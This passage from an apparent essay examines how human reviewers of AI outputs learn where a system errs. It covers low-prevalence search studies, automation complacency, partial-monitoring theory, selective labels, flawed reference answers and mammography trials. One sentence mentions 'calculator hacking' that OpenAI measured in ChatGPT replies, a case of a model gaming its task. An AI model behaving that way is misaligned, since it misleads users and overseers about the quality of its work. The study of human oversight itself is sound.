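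Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) replicated concept change online in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, and found that feedback reverses it. Their 51 participants judged whether dots were blue, both with and without feedback after each trial. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue after the drop. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue and even rejected some dots at the bluest end of the range. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave a similar pattern, although concept change did not appear in participants who had done the feedback condition first.

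Lyu and colleagues propose that people try to correct whatever they can see going wrong. Without feedback, a person can see only how often she says "blue". When that becomes rare, she may suspect that she has become too strict and relax her standard. With feedback, she can see her mistakes, and most of them are now false alarms. For example, a searcher who misses 16% of targets and wrongly reports 16% of non-targets makes eight mistakes of each kind in 100 trials at 50% prevalence. At 10% prevalence, she makes 14.4 false alarms and only 1.6 misses. Although the feedback is accurate, nine of every ten corrections give her reason to report fewer targets.

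The same contrast appears in search tasks. In the conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. The 98 who received no feedback showed neither effect, but they made more false alarms. Cox tested the two groups in separate experiments and did not assign people to feedback or no feedback within a single study. Also, a target that appears in one trial in five isn't very rare.

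Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, studied a task closer to professional checking. They asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience, most of them medical technologists, to identify blast cells, whose presence in the blood is often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast cell if they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. The professionals shifted less than the novices. Feedback did not improve either group's ability to tell blast cells from other cells.

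Participants who did the feedback trials first also stayed conservative through 120 later trials without feedback, in which half the cells were blasts. A reviewer who has learned from one version of an AI system that errors are rare could likewise remain too reluctant to report them after an update makes them common. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions by Wolfe, found that feedback at low prevalence made people more conservative in the following block, while feedback at high prevalence made them less conservative.

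Accurate feedback can therefore increase misses, at least when it follows every decision and people already know roughly what a target looks like. Reviewers may still be better off with feedback, because it also reduces false alarms. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, reviewing earlier work, point out that people can become conservative even without feedback if they know that targets are rare. Someone who has read that a system is 99% accurate already knows that its errors are rare.

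Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game also learned from feedback where Marvin erred, but its errors were frequent and shared visible features. When errors are rare, a reviewer learns from feedback that the system is usually right long before she learns where it is wrong. After 100 outputs at a 1% error rate, she has had about 99 confirmations and one correction. She needs about 400 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the region from the example.

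Changing what people believe about their own misses can counter this. Kunar and colleagues showed 60 untrained people mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, some participants read that they were missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. The figures were invented, but these participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback. They also made more false alarms, and the groups did not differ in their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. Deception would be hard to sustain in a workplace. Inserting cases with known answers is a more honest alternative, but in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target inserted.

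### Watching a machine that seldom fails

People who supervise a machine often have other work to do, and this affects what they notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

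After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this *complacency*. The constant condition included both reliable and unreliable automation, so the lack of variation seems to explain the result better than a high success rate alone. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

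Calling people "complacent" implies that they should have watched more closely, but the detection rate alone can't show that. A pilot who also has two manual tasks may sensibly spend less time on the automated one, which seldom requires her to act. Whether she spends too little depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm each failure does. The same is true of a reviewer deciding which outputs to check.

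Experiments with repeated failures may also overestimate how well people detect them, because each failure a person notices reminds her that the automation can fail. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, removed that reminder by having the automation fail only once. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at noticing this failure than people monitoring the engines under manual control were at noticing malfunctions. They were also more likely to notice the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten.

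People who did only the complex monitoring task detected the failure equally well early and late. But people who did only a simple vigilance task got worse over time, and so did people with three tasks. So taking away a reviewer's other duties may help only if the checking itself keeps her engaged. Approving a long run of short, similar outputs is more like the simple task.

### What people infer from a few failures

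Even when people notice every failure they meet, a small sample can mislead them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this in 2004 by comparing people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by drawing outcomes from it. In one problem, participants chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who drew outcomes. The second group acted as if the 20% chance of getting nothing were smaller than it was.

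Much of the explanation is statistical. Participants typically drew only about 15 times across both options, and small samples often contain fewer rare events than the true odds suggest. Suppose many people each see 50 outputs from a system that errs 1% of the time. About 60% of them will see no errors, so the system will look flawless to the typical user. The others will see at least one, which suggests an error rate of 2% or more. The observed rates still average 1% across everyone. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to their later draws, which would reduce the influence of an early failure after a long run of successes.

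A few users will find that their first attempts at a task with an AI system go badly. They may stop using it for that task and so get no further evidence that could change their minds. Jerker Denrell and James March described this general pattern in 2001 as the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Users whose first attempts go well keep using the system and can still find out that they were too optimistic, if they notice the errors. Rare failures can thus produce a majority who trust a system too much and a minority who avoid it where it works well.

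In the experiment with AI-drawn diagrams by Anthis and colleagues, participants could neither miss a failure nor stop watching. They saw a summary of the tool's ten attempts, including the percentage of errors, and then bid for the chance to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. If the tool had kept its earlier success rate, that chance would have been worth 45 cents to those who had seen one error and 25 cents to those who had seen five, a difference of 20 cents. The two groups' average bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants may have discounted the record because they had to write the instructions themselves and might write them badly. Even so, their weak response resembles the slow revision of beliefs that Biswas and colleagues observed.

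Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy work seems unpredictable. The averages were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them somewhat more than errors on complex diagrams did. In an exploratory analysis of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on simple diagrams.

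Anthis and colleagues suggest that users' reliance on a system depends on whether its pattern of errors matches what they expect and how clearly they can see that pattern. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see in both conditions because all the errors fell at one end of the range. The researchers expect that errors tied to something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in a label, would reduce reliance more. But if such errors are also rare, most users will not have seen enough of them to react.

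### From the laboratory to very reliable systems

Most of this evidence comes from failures or targets far more common than an AI system's errors in work it is good at.

| Evidence | How often the target or failure occurred |
|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, AI-drawn diagrams | 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Cox, letter search | 20% or 80% |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, blast cells | 20% or 50% |
| Lyu and colleagues, dots and shapes | 10% or 50% |
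| Caruso and colleagues, low-prevalence conditions | mostly 2–5% |
| Kunar and colleagues, mammograms | 4% |
| Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 experiment | 1% or 50% |
| Mitroff and Biggs, rarest items | below 0.15% |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, automation | one failure |

On difficult tasks, even a strong system may err as often as the tool in the diagram experiment, and the experiment's results then apply fairly directly. But the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT occurred in about 0.035% of replies. Only the Airport Scanner data include targets that might be that rare.

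People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, and it seems reasonable to assume that this continues below 1%. The trend holds for letters, luggage and medical images, among both novices and professionals, and nothing suggests that it reverses at lower frequencies. The size of the effect is harder to extrapolate because the two best sources report differently shaped curves. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relationship between prevalence and criterion. If it continued, a fall from 1% to 0.01% would shift the criterion by only another 0.05 standard deviations. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold fall in frequency reduces detection by the same amount, so detection would keep getting worse as errors became rarer.

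The results may disagree partly because the meta-analysis concerns how common targets are overall, while the game data concern how common each item is among many. The game is closer to the situation of a reviewer whose system makes many kinds of error, but its figures may partly reflect how hard the rare items were to see.

Two other differences make a numerical forecast unreliable. Participants in search experiments know what they are looking for, whereas a reviewer may not have a clear idea of what an AI system's next mistake will look like. Her sensitivity could therefore be lower than theirs, and it might change as errors become rarer. But she may also care more about the result, which could help her miss fewer errors. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task.

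An experimenter measuring the effect directly at an error rate of 0.1% would need 20,000 trials per person to show each participant 20 errors, which is why Mitroff and Biggs used a game with millions of trials.

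## What can be learned when the truth is late, partial or missing

Even a reviewer who notices every error she is shown can learn only if she finds out the truth. Feedback is often selective, because checking an output may reveal an error that accepting it would hide. Learning theory studies how well the best possible learner, human or machine, could do under these conditions. The limits apply to everyone, and people without feedback may fall considerably short of them.

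### A game with hidden losses

Theorists study this problem as a repeated game called *partial monitoring*. In the version in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012), two tables define the game. One gives the learner's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the other gives the feedback she sees. She knows both tables in advance, but during play she sees only the feedback, not the outcome or the loss itself.

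The table below combines the two for a reviewer of AI outputs. As in the thousand-case example, a check costs one unit and an error that gets through costs 20. She may also be able to take a precaution, which prevents the harm without showing whether there was an error. For example, a doctor can put a patient in the support programme whatever the software predicts. An audit, such as a review by a panel of specialists, reveals the truth but costs three units.

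| Action | Loss if the output is right | Loss if it is wrong | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 20 | Nothing |
| Check | 1 | 1 | Whether the output was right |
| Take a precaution | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Audit | 3 | 3 | Whether the output was right |

Few reviewers have all four options, and how well a reviewer can learn depends on which ones she has.

The standard measure of learning is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen in hindsight and repeated every time. If she takes action *a*ₜ in case *t* and the outcome is *x*ₜ, her regret after *n* cases is

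*R*ₙ = Σ *L*(*a*ₜ, *x*ₜ) − minₐ Σ *L*(*a*, *x*ₜ)

where *L* is the loss table and both sums run over the *n* cases. If regret grows more slowly than *n*, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as if she had known the best action from the start. If regret grows in proportion to *n*, she never catches up.

Local distrust means acting differently in different regions, so a single fixed action for all cases may be a low standard. The reviewer can raise it by playing a separate game for each kind of case. In the failure region from the example, the best fixed action is to check, and elsewhere it is to accept. Each game's *n* counts only the cases of that kind.

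### What the available actions reveal

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a theorem that sorts every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes. The classes differ in how fast regret grows for the best possible learner in the worst case:

- In a trivial game, regret is zero.
- In an easy game, it grows as √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors.
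- In a hard game, it grows as *n*^(2/3).
- In a hopeless game, it grows in proportion to *n*.

If the number of cases grows a hundredfold, regret grows by a factor of about 10 in an easy game, 22 in a hard one and 100 in a hopeless one. The theorem covers *adversarial* games, in which outcomes can follow any sequence. Bartók and colleagues had earlier established the same four classes for *stochastic* games, in which each outcome comes independently from one fixed distribution.

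A game's class depends on its pairs of *neighbours*. With two outcomes, two actions are neighbours if each is best over some range of error rates and they tie where their ranges meet. The game is easy if, for every pair, feedback from the two actions and any others that tie with them at that point is enough to estimate the difference between the pair's losses. It is hard if estimating the difference for some pair also requires feedback from other actions, and hopeless if, for some pair, even feedback from all the actions is not enough. A game with no neighbours is trivial, because one action is best whatever happens.

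A reviewer who can only accept or check is in an easy game. Each action is better on one side of the 5% break-even point, so the two are neighbours. Checking shows her whether the output was right, so she can work out the loss from accepting it. Theorists call this kind of game *apple tasting*. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a learner who can taste an apple, which shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable, or sell it untasted and never find out.

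The √*n* comes from an argument by Bartók and colleagues. Suppose accepting is better than checking by an average of Δ per case. The reviewer needs roughly 1/Δ² checks to establish this and loses an average of Δ on each, or about 1/Δ in total. She also can't lose more than Δ*n*, which is what she would lose by checking every case. The smaller of these two amounts never exceeds √*n*, whatever Δ is. If checking is better, she loses nothing by checking. But she needs strong evidence before she stops, because she can't learn from accepted outputs that she stopped too soon.

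The game becomes hard if the reviewer has no low-loss way to check a case and can only accept, take a precaution or order an audit. An audit is never the best choice for the case at hand, since a precaution prevents the same harm with a third of the loss. But only an audit reveals anything, so she has to order some purely to learn. If she audits *m* cases, she incurs a loss proportional to *m* and learns the error rate to within about 1/√*m*. An estimate that far off may lead her to choose the wrong action, which adds a loss of up to about 1/√*m* in each of the *n* cases. The total, *m* + *n*/√*m*, is smallest when *m* is on the order of *n*^(2/3), and regret is then of the same order.

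Lattimore and Szepesvári show that the loss charged for information can change which class a game belongs to. In their example, a spam filter labels each message as spam or not spam and loses 1 if it is wrong. It can also answer "don't know" and lose *c*, and it finds out the true label only when it does this. The game is easy if *c* is above zero but no more than ½, and hard if *c* is higher. Even a filter that considers both labels equally likely expects to lose only ½ by guessing, so when *c* is higher than that, answering "don't know" is worthwhile only for the information it provides. Cheaper audits can therefore help a reviewer learn at a faster rate, as well as saving money on each audit.

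If the reviewer can only accept or take a precaution, she cannot learn which is better, because neither action shows her whether the system erred. Suppose the system errs on either 2% or 8% of cases. At 2%, the average loss is 0.4 per case from accepting and 1 from a precaution, so each precaution adds 0.6 of avoidable loss. At 8%, the average loss from accepting rises to 1.6, so each acceptance adds 0.6 of avoidable loss. She observes the same thing at both error rates, so she has no reason to act differently. If she accepts half the time, her avoidable loss averages 0.3 per case at either rate, and any other proportion increases it at one of them. However many cases she handles, only information from outside the game, such as the developer's test results, can help her choose.

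Some games require no learning. If checks cost nothing, she can check everything, and if a check costs more than 20 units, she should accept everything, even outputs she knows are wrong.

These classes describe what the best learner can achieve, but that learner may still need many cases. In *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand (2024) applied the accept-or-check game to a deployed classifier. A check has a loss of 1 and a missed error has a loss of 1/τ, where τ is the highest tolerable error rate. Setting τ to 5% gives the first two rows of the table above. They simulated classifiers with ten classes and an overall error rate below 10%, and a learning program had to find the predicted classes whose error rates exceeded τ.

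When errors were concentrated in some classes and some classes were more common than others, the program needed 62% fewer checks than a fixed schedule at a τ of 20%, but only 18% fewer at 2.5%. It was about as accurate as the fixed schedule. Deciding adaptively when to stop checking saved the smallest share of checks at the lowest tolerance, where clearing a class takes many flawless cases. The program was also given the ten classes in advance, whereas a reviewer may have to discover which features define a failure region.

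This kind of feedback can also make it harder for a learner to find a rule. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) study a learner who predicts one of two labels for each case and sees the true label only after predicting "1". For a reviewer, "1" could mean that she expects an error and checks. Suppose one of the rules she is considering predicts the system's errors perfectly. If she always sees the truth, her worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of cases. If she sees the truth only after predicting "1", it can also grow as the square root of the number of cases, and this happens for some sets of rules where the number would otherwise have stayed below a fixed limit.

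A reviewer with a backlog can choose which cases to take first, which might reduce mistakes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that if some rule is perfect, the number of mistakes a learner makes with this choice follows one of four patterns: it stays bounded, grows no faster than log *n*, grows roughly as √*n* or grows in proportion to *n*. If no rule is perfect, regret still grows roughly as √*n* at best, even with this choice.

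### When the truth comes late

Learning the truth late is usually less harmful than never learning it. Suppose the doctor with the readmission software discharges ten patients a day and, for each one, either accepts a low-risk prediction or enrols the patient in the support programme as a precaution. Unlike in the table, accepting a prediction reveals whether it was right, but only after 30 days. At any time she is waiting for up to 300 outcomes.

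*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that in stochastic problems, delay adds to the regret from each inferior action at most the largest number of its outcomes outstanding at once, multiplied by what that action loses per case. If the software errs on 8% of these patients, each acceptance loses 0.6 units, so the delay adds at most 180 units, however long the doctor works. If accepting never revealed the truth, she could lose 180 units every 600 patients, or every two months, indefinitely.

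How the learner acts while she waits also matters. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) compare two standard methods for choosing among several options in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*. One always takes the option that currently looks most promising. It can incur a loss from the delay once per option, because it may wait for news of one before trying the next. The other rotates among all the options it hasn't yet ruled out, so it waits for news of all of them at the same time and avoids most of the extra loss.

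Delay does more damage in adversarial problems. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of a learner in turn. With a delay of 300 cases, it needs 301 copies so that each receives its last result before deciding again. Each copy therefore learns from only one case in 301. If the upper bound on regret would otherwise grow as √*n*, it becomes √301, or about 17, times as large. They had matching lower bounds only for problems in which the learner eventually sees the loss that every action would have caused.

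Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, later found the best possible regret rate, up to a constant factor, for learners who see only the loss of the action they took. With *k* actions and a total delay of *D* over all cases, regret is on the order of √(*kn*) + √(*D* log *k*). If every case has the same delay, *D* is proportional to *n*, so regret still grows as √*n*. Delay therefore increases regret in adversarial problems too, but does not prevent learning.

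This contrast between late and missing truth weakens if the system changes while the learner waits. Vernade, György and Mann (2020) point out in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* that each abrupt change adds new regret from the delay. If the provider replaces the doctor's software every two months, a 30-day delay could add up to 180 units of regret with each version, or 1,080 a year. If outcomes took two months to arrive, she would learn how each version performed only after its replacement, and regret would grow in proportion to *n*, as if the truth never came. This assumes that results for the old version provide no information about the new one.

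An early signal can sometimes stand in for the late truth. The doctor might record within a day or two whether each patient has called the clinic, and learn over time how often such calls precede readmission. Vernade and colleagues show that a learner can keep up with a changing environment this way if the relationship between the signal and the final outcome stays the same. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, found that early signals do not improve the rate if that relationship can change arbitrarily. If the relationship is stable, early signals help when there are fewer possible signals than cases in the delay. With two actions, five possible signals and a delay of 300 cases, the rate falls by a factor of about 6.6, from √(302*n*) to √(7*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

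### When the missing cases are not a random sample

Missing outcomes do limited harm if they go missing at random. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that if a share *p* of outcomes arrives immediately and the rest are lost, regret rises by a factor of about 1/*p*. A reviewer who learns the truth about a random quarter of her cases needs roughly four times as many cases to learn as much.

Learning is much harder if the chance of hearing about an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Customers who receive AI-written invoices may complain when overcharged and keep quiet when undercharged. Someone who learns only from complaints will then find the overcharges and miss the undercharges, however many invoices go out. When delay depends on the outcome, Lancewicki and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to wait until nearly all the outcomes have arrived. The closer the options are in value,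 the fewer outcomes can still be missing, and the guarantee is of no use if too many never arrive.

The reviewer's own judgment can also decide which outcomes she sees. Suppose she receives 1,000 scans from the old machine. She checks the 200 that look odd to her, finds 60 errors, and accepts the other 800 without ever following them up. Two quite different systems could produce this record:

| | Errors in the 200 checked scans | Errors in the 800 accepted scans | Overall error rate | Loss from accepting the 800 |
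|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 10 | 7% | 200 |
| System B | 60 | 90 | 15% | 1,800 |

Checking the 800 would cost 800 units, so she is right to accept them from System A but not from System B. She cannot tell from her records which system she has, and more scans would not help. Applying the error rate in the checked scans to all of them gives 30%, which is too high for either system, while counting only the errors she knows about gives 6%, which is too low for either.

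Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem *selective labels* in 2017, with judges' bail decisions as an example. A judge finds out whether a defendant commits a new crime only after releasing them. The truth is therefore known only for the accepted cases, the released defendants, which is the opposite of the scans. Statistical adjustment is difficult in both settings because decision-makers respond to unrecorded details, such as a defendant's manner in court or an odd texture in a scan. Two cases with identical records can therefore differ in whatever led someone to check one and accept the other.

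The reviewer can check any scan for one unit, so her game is easy according to the theorem. She fails to learn only because she checks just the scans that look odd. If she also spent 80 units checking 80 randomly chosen accepted scans, she would find about one error on average with System A and nine with System B. A judge, by contrast, cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used differences between judges, because a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter one would have jailed. This works if courts assign cases more or less at random, but it provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

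### When the reference answer is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the reference answer a reviewer uses to check an output is correct once it becomes available. In practice, this answer often comes from an expert, a database or an earlier measurement, and it can be wrong too.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the reference in 2%, independently of each other. In 10,000 cases, only the reference is wrong in 198, only the AI is wrong in 98, and both are wrong in 2. If the answers are yes or no, they differ in 296 cases, and the reference is wrong in 67% of those. A reviewer who treats the reference as correct will estimate the AI's error rate at 2.96%, almost three times the true rate.

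When the AI and the reference disagree, the chance that the reference is wrong depends on how often the AI errs. With the same reference, that chance would be only about 8% if the AI erred in 20% of cases, but about 95% if it erred in 0.1%. A habit of siding with the reference can therefore be sensible with one version of a system and harmful with a later, more accurate one.

If the reviewer knows the reference's error rate *r*, she can correct for it. For yes-or-no answers with independent errors, the AI's error rate is (*d* − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*), where *d* is the rate of disagreement. With *d* at 2.96% and *r* at 2%, this gives the right answer, 1%. But a small mistake about *r* has a large effect. If she believed *r* was 2.5%, she would put the AI's error rate at about 0.5%. If she knows nothing about *r*, she can't tell whether the AI or the reference is more accurate, because an AI that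 errs in 2% of cases and a reference that errs in 1% would also disagree 2.96% of the time.

An unreliable reference can also create a false failure region. Suppose that, on one kind of case, the reference is wrong 15% of the time and the AI 1%. They will disagree in 15.7% of these cases, and the AI will seem to have a failure region much like the one in the thousand-case example. But the AI will be right in about 95% of the disagreements. A reviewer who overrides the AI on this kind of case will be rejecting its answers where they are most useful.

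Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (*TheoPhysEval*, 2026) found wrong reference answers when they tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. Experts supplied the problems and their own solutions. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and most of the answers were numbers that were hard to guess. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with access to software tools and the web, answered 49 correctly.

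The researchers at first marked several more of the system's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with the system's answer. An automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers allowed for the different choices the AI systems had made. Without the corrections, readers would have concluded that the system was unreliable on problems where the experts had made mistakes.

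Returning to the experts worked because a physicist can verify a calculation once someone has questioned it. But this feedback was selective, because the experts took a second look only when an AI system's answer conflicted with the reference solution. If an expert and a system had made the same mistake, the system's wrong answer would have counted as correct. Independent mistakes would rarely produce the same hard-to-guess number, but some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so their mistakes may not all have been independent of the systems'.

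## The feedback that experts and AI users need

Learning theory shows what the best possible learner could achieve with a given kind of feedback. Psychologists have studied when long experience makes a doctor's, firefighter's or trader's judgment reliable. Their findings also apply to a person's sense of when an AI system is likely to be wrong.

### When experience produces skill

The standard account comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often flawed, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often excellent. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation calls up a pattern from memory.

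This works only if two conditions hold. The environment must offer valid cues, observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care evidently had both. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by questioning them about particular cases. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders lack the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict its future value. Valid cues don't have to predict every outcome correctly. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment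 because a skilled player can identify favourable bets, even though she will lose some of them.

By that standard, the failure region in the thousand-case example provides a valid cue, since outputs inside it are about 57 times as likely to be wrong as those outside. The second condition is harder for the reviewer to meet, because she sees only seven or eight errors from the region in a thousand cases. Kahneman and Klein regard predicting loan defaults as a low-validity task because so few loans default. They recommend leaving it to algorithms, which are better than people at finding weak cues and applying them consistently. A statistical analysis of the reviewer's records may likewise reveal a failure region before she notices it herself.

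An AI user can't tell whether her intuitions about a system are reliable by how sure she feels. Kahneman and Klein argue that no subjective marker separates skilled intuitions from unskilled ones, and that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about individual candidates afterwards. He and Klein therefore advise people to ask whether the environment is predictable and whether the person making the judgment has had a chance to learn it.

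Robin Hogarth called environments that teach people the wrong lesson *wicked environments*. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, contrast them with kind environments, where feedback is clear and immediate. In Hogarth's most compelling example, as Kahneman and Klein retell it, an early 20th-century physician often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A reviewer of AI transcripts could make a similar mistake. If she distrusts the system on one dialect, rewrites those transcripts and files her versions as the correct ones, the system will appear in the records to fail on that dialect whether or not it does.

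Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth described a more ordinary case of misleading feedback in 1978. As Larrick and Feiler explain, a manager learns how well the people she hires perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, which is another case of selective labels. If 70% of all applicants would do well, about 70% of her hires will do well even if she picks them at random, and she will remember many successes that seem to confirm her judgment.

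An accurate AI system can give its user the same false confirmation. Suppose the system errs on ten of 1,000 outputs, and the user rejects the 100 that feel wrong. If her feelings are unrelated to the errors, about nine of the 900 outputs she accepts will be wrong, and 99% will be right. If her feelings catch half the errors, five of the 900 will be wrong, and 99.4% will be right. Even if she later learned whether each accepted output was right, she would struggle to tell these two cases apart. She would learn more from the rejected outputs, but she would have to check them. About one in 100 would be wrong in the first case and five in the second.

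In 1992, James Shanteau examined which features of a task allow expertise to develop. Kahneman and Klein report that his review found real expertise in professions including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful and feedback was good. They also did better when the thing they were judging stayed the same, but an AI system changes when it is updated.

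### A separate skill

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule among professionals. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one domain transfers little to another.

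Knowing when to distrust an AI system is a separate skill, and an expert in the subject may lack it. A radiologist has had years of feedback on her own judgments, but perhaps very little on the system's. She has learned what cancers look like, while the system's errors may depend on the make of the scanner or how the hospital compresses its images, which she has had little reason to notice. If she expects the system to make mistakes on the scans she finds hard, she may check the wrong ones.

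A subject expert can recognise some wrong outputs unaided, so she supplies part of her own feedback. But the players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game could not judge the objects themselves, and they still learned where the AI, Marvin, erred because the game showed them the correct answers. Subject knowledge is therefore useful mainly as a source of feedback, and a person who has another source may not need it.

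A medical study that Larrick and Feiler describe suggests that assistance can also disrupt an expert's usual method. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from lists of the features visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees were more accurate when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate when they used it. The lists were accurate but included irrelevant details, and the experienced doctors did better when they examined the picture in their own way. The study did not involve AI, but software that highlights suspicious areas also directs a doctor's attention, so her accuracy without the software may not predict her accuracy with it.

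### Breast screening

A radiologist who recalls a woman for further tests usually finds out fairly soon whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer may be found only when symptoms appear months later. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the final scheduled round.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence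 interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of 20%, the margin the researchers had set for calling AI-supported screening no worse, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a 12% reduction, although it could easily have arisen by chance.

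The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening with AI support is stronger. They detected 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The known cancers are only those found at screening or during the two years of follow-up. According to ecancer, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore probably had counterparts in the other group that nobody detected during follow-up, and so were not counted as misses. Some of those would appear later, and others might never cause symptoms.

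A radiologist can learn little from her own misses. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year with AI support, the trial's rate implies about eight interval cancers, which would be diagnosed over the following two years. ecancer cites estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram, or about two of her eight. Even if the hospital tells her about both, two cases are too few for her to work out what kind of mammogram the software handles badly.

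A trial can pool the experience of many radiologists, but MASAI still recorded only 175 interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues found that detection improved consistently across age and breast density, and that it improved for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. These categories are broad, so a small failure region could easily lie within one.

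Selective feedback can also make an update look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system on past cases. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Radiologists who judged the update by the cancers they had found would see a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better on the cancers that screening had missed.

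### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have some of the best feedback of any profession. They learn the outcome within a day or so, whatever they predicted, and their predictions don't affect the weather. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. Even so, Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict routine temperature and precipitation better than hail.

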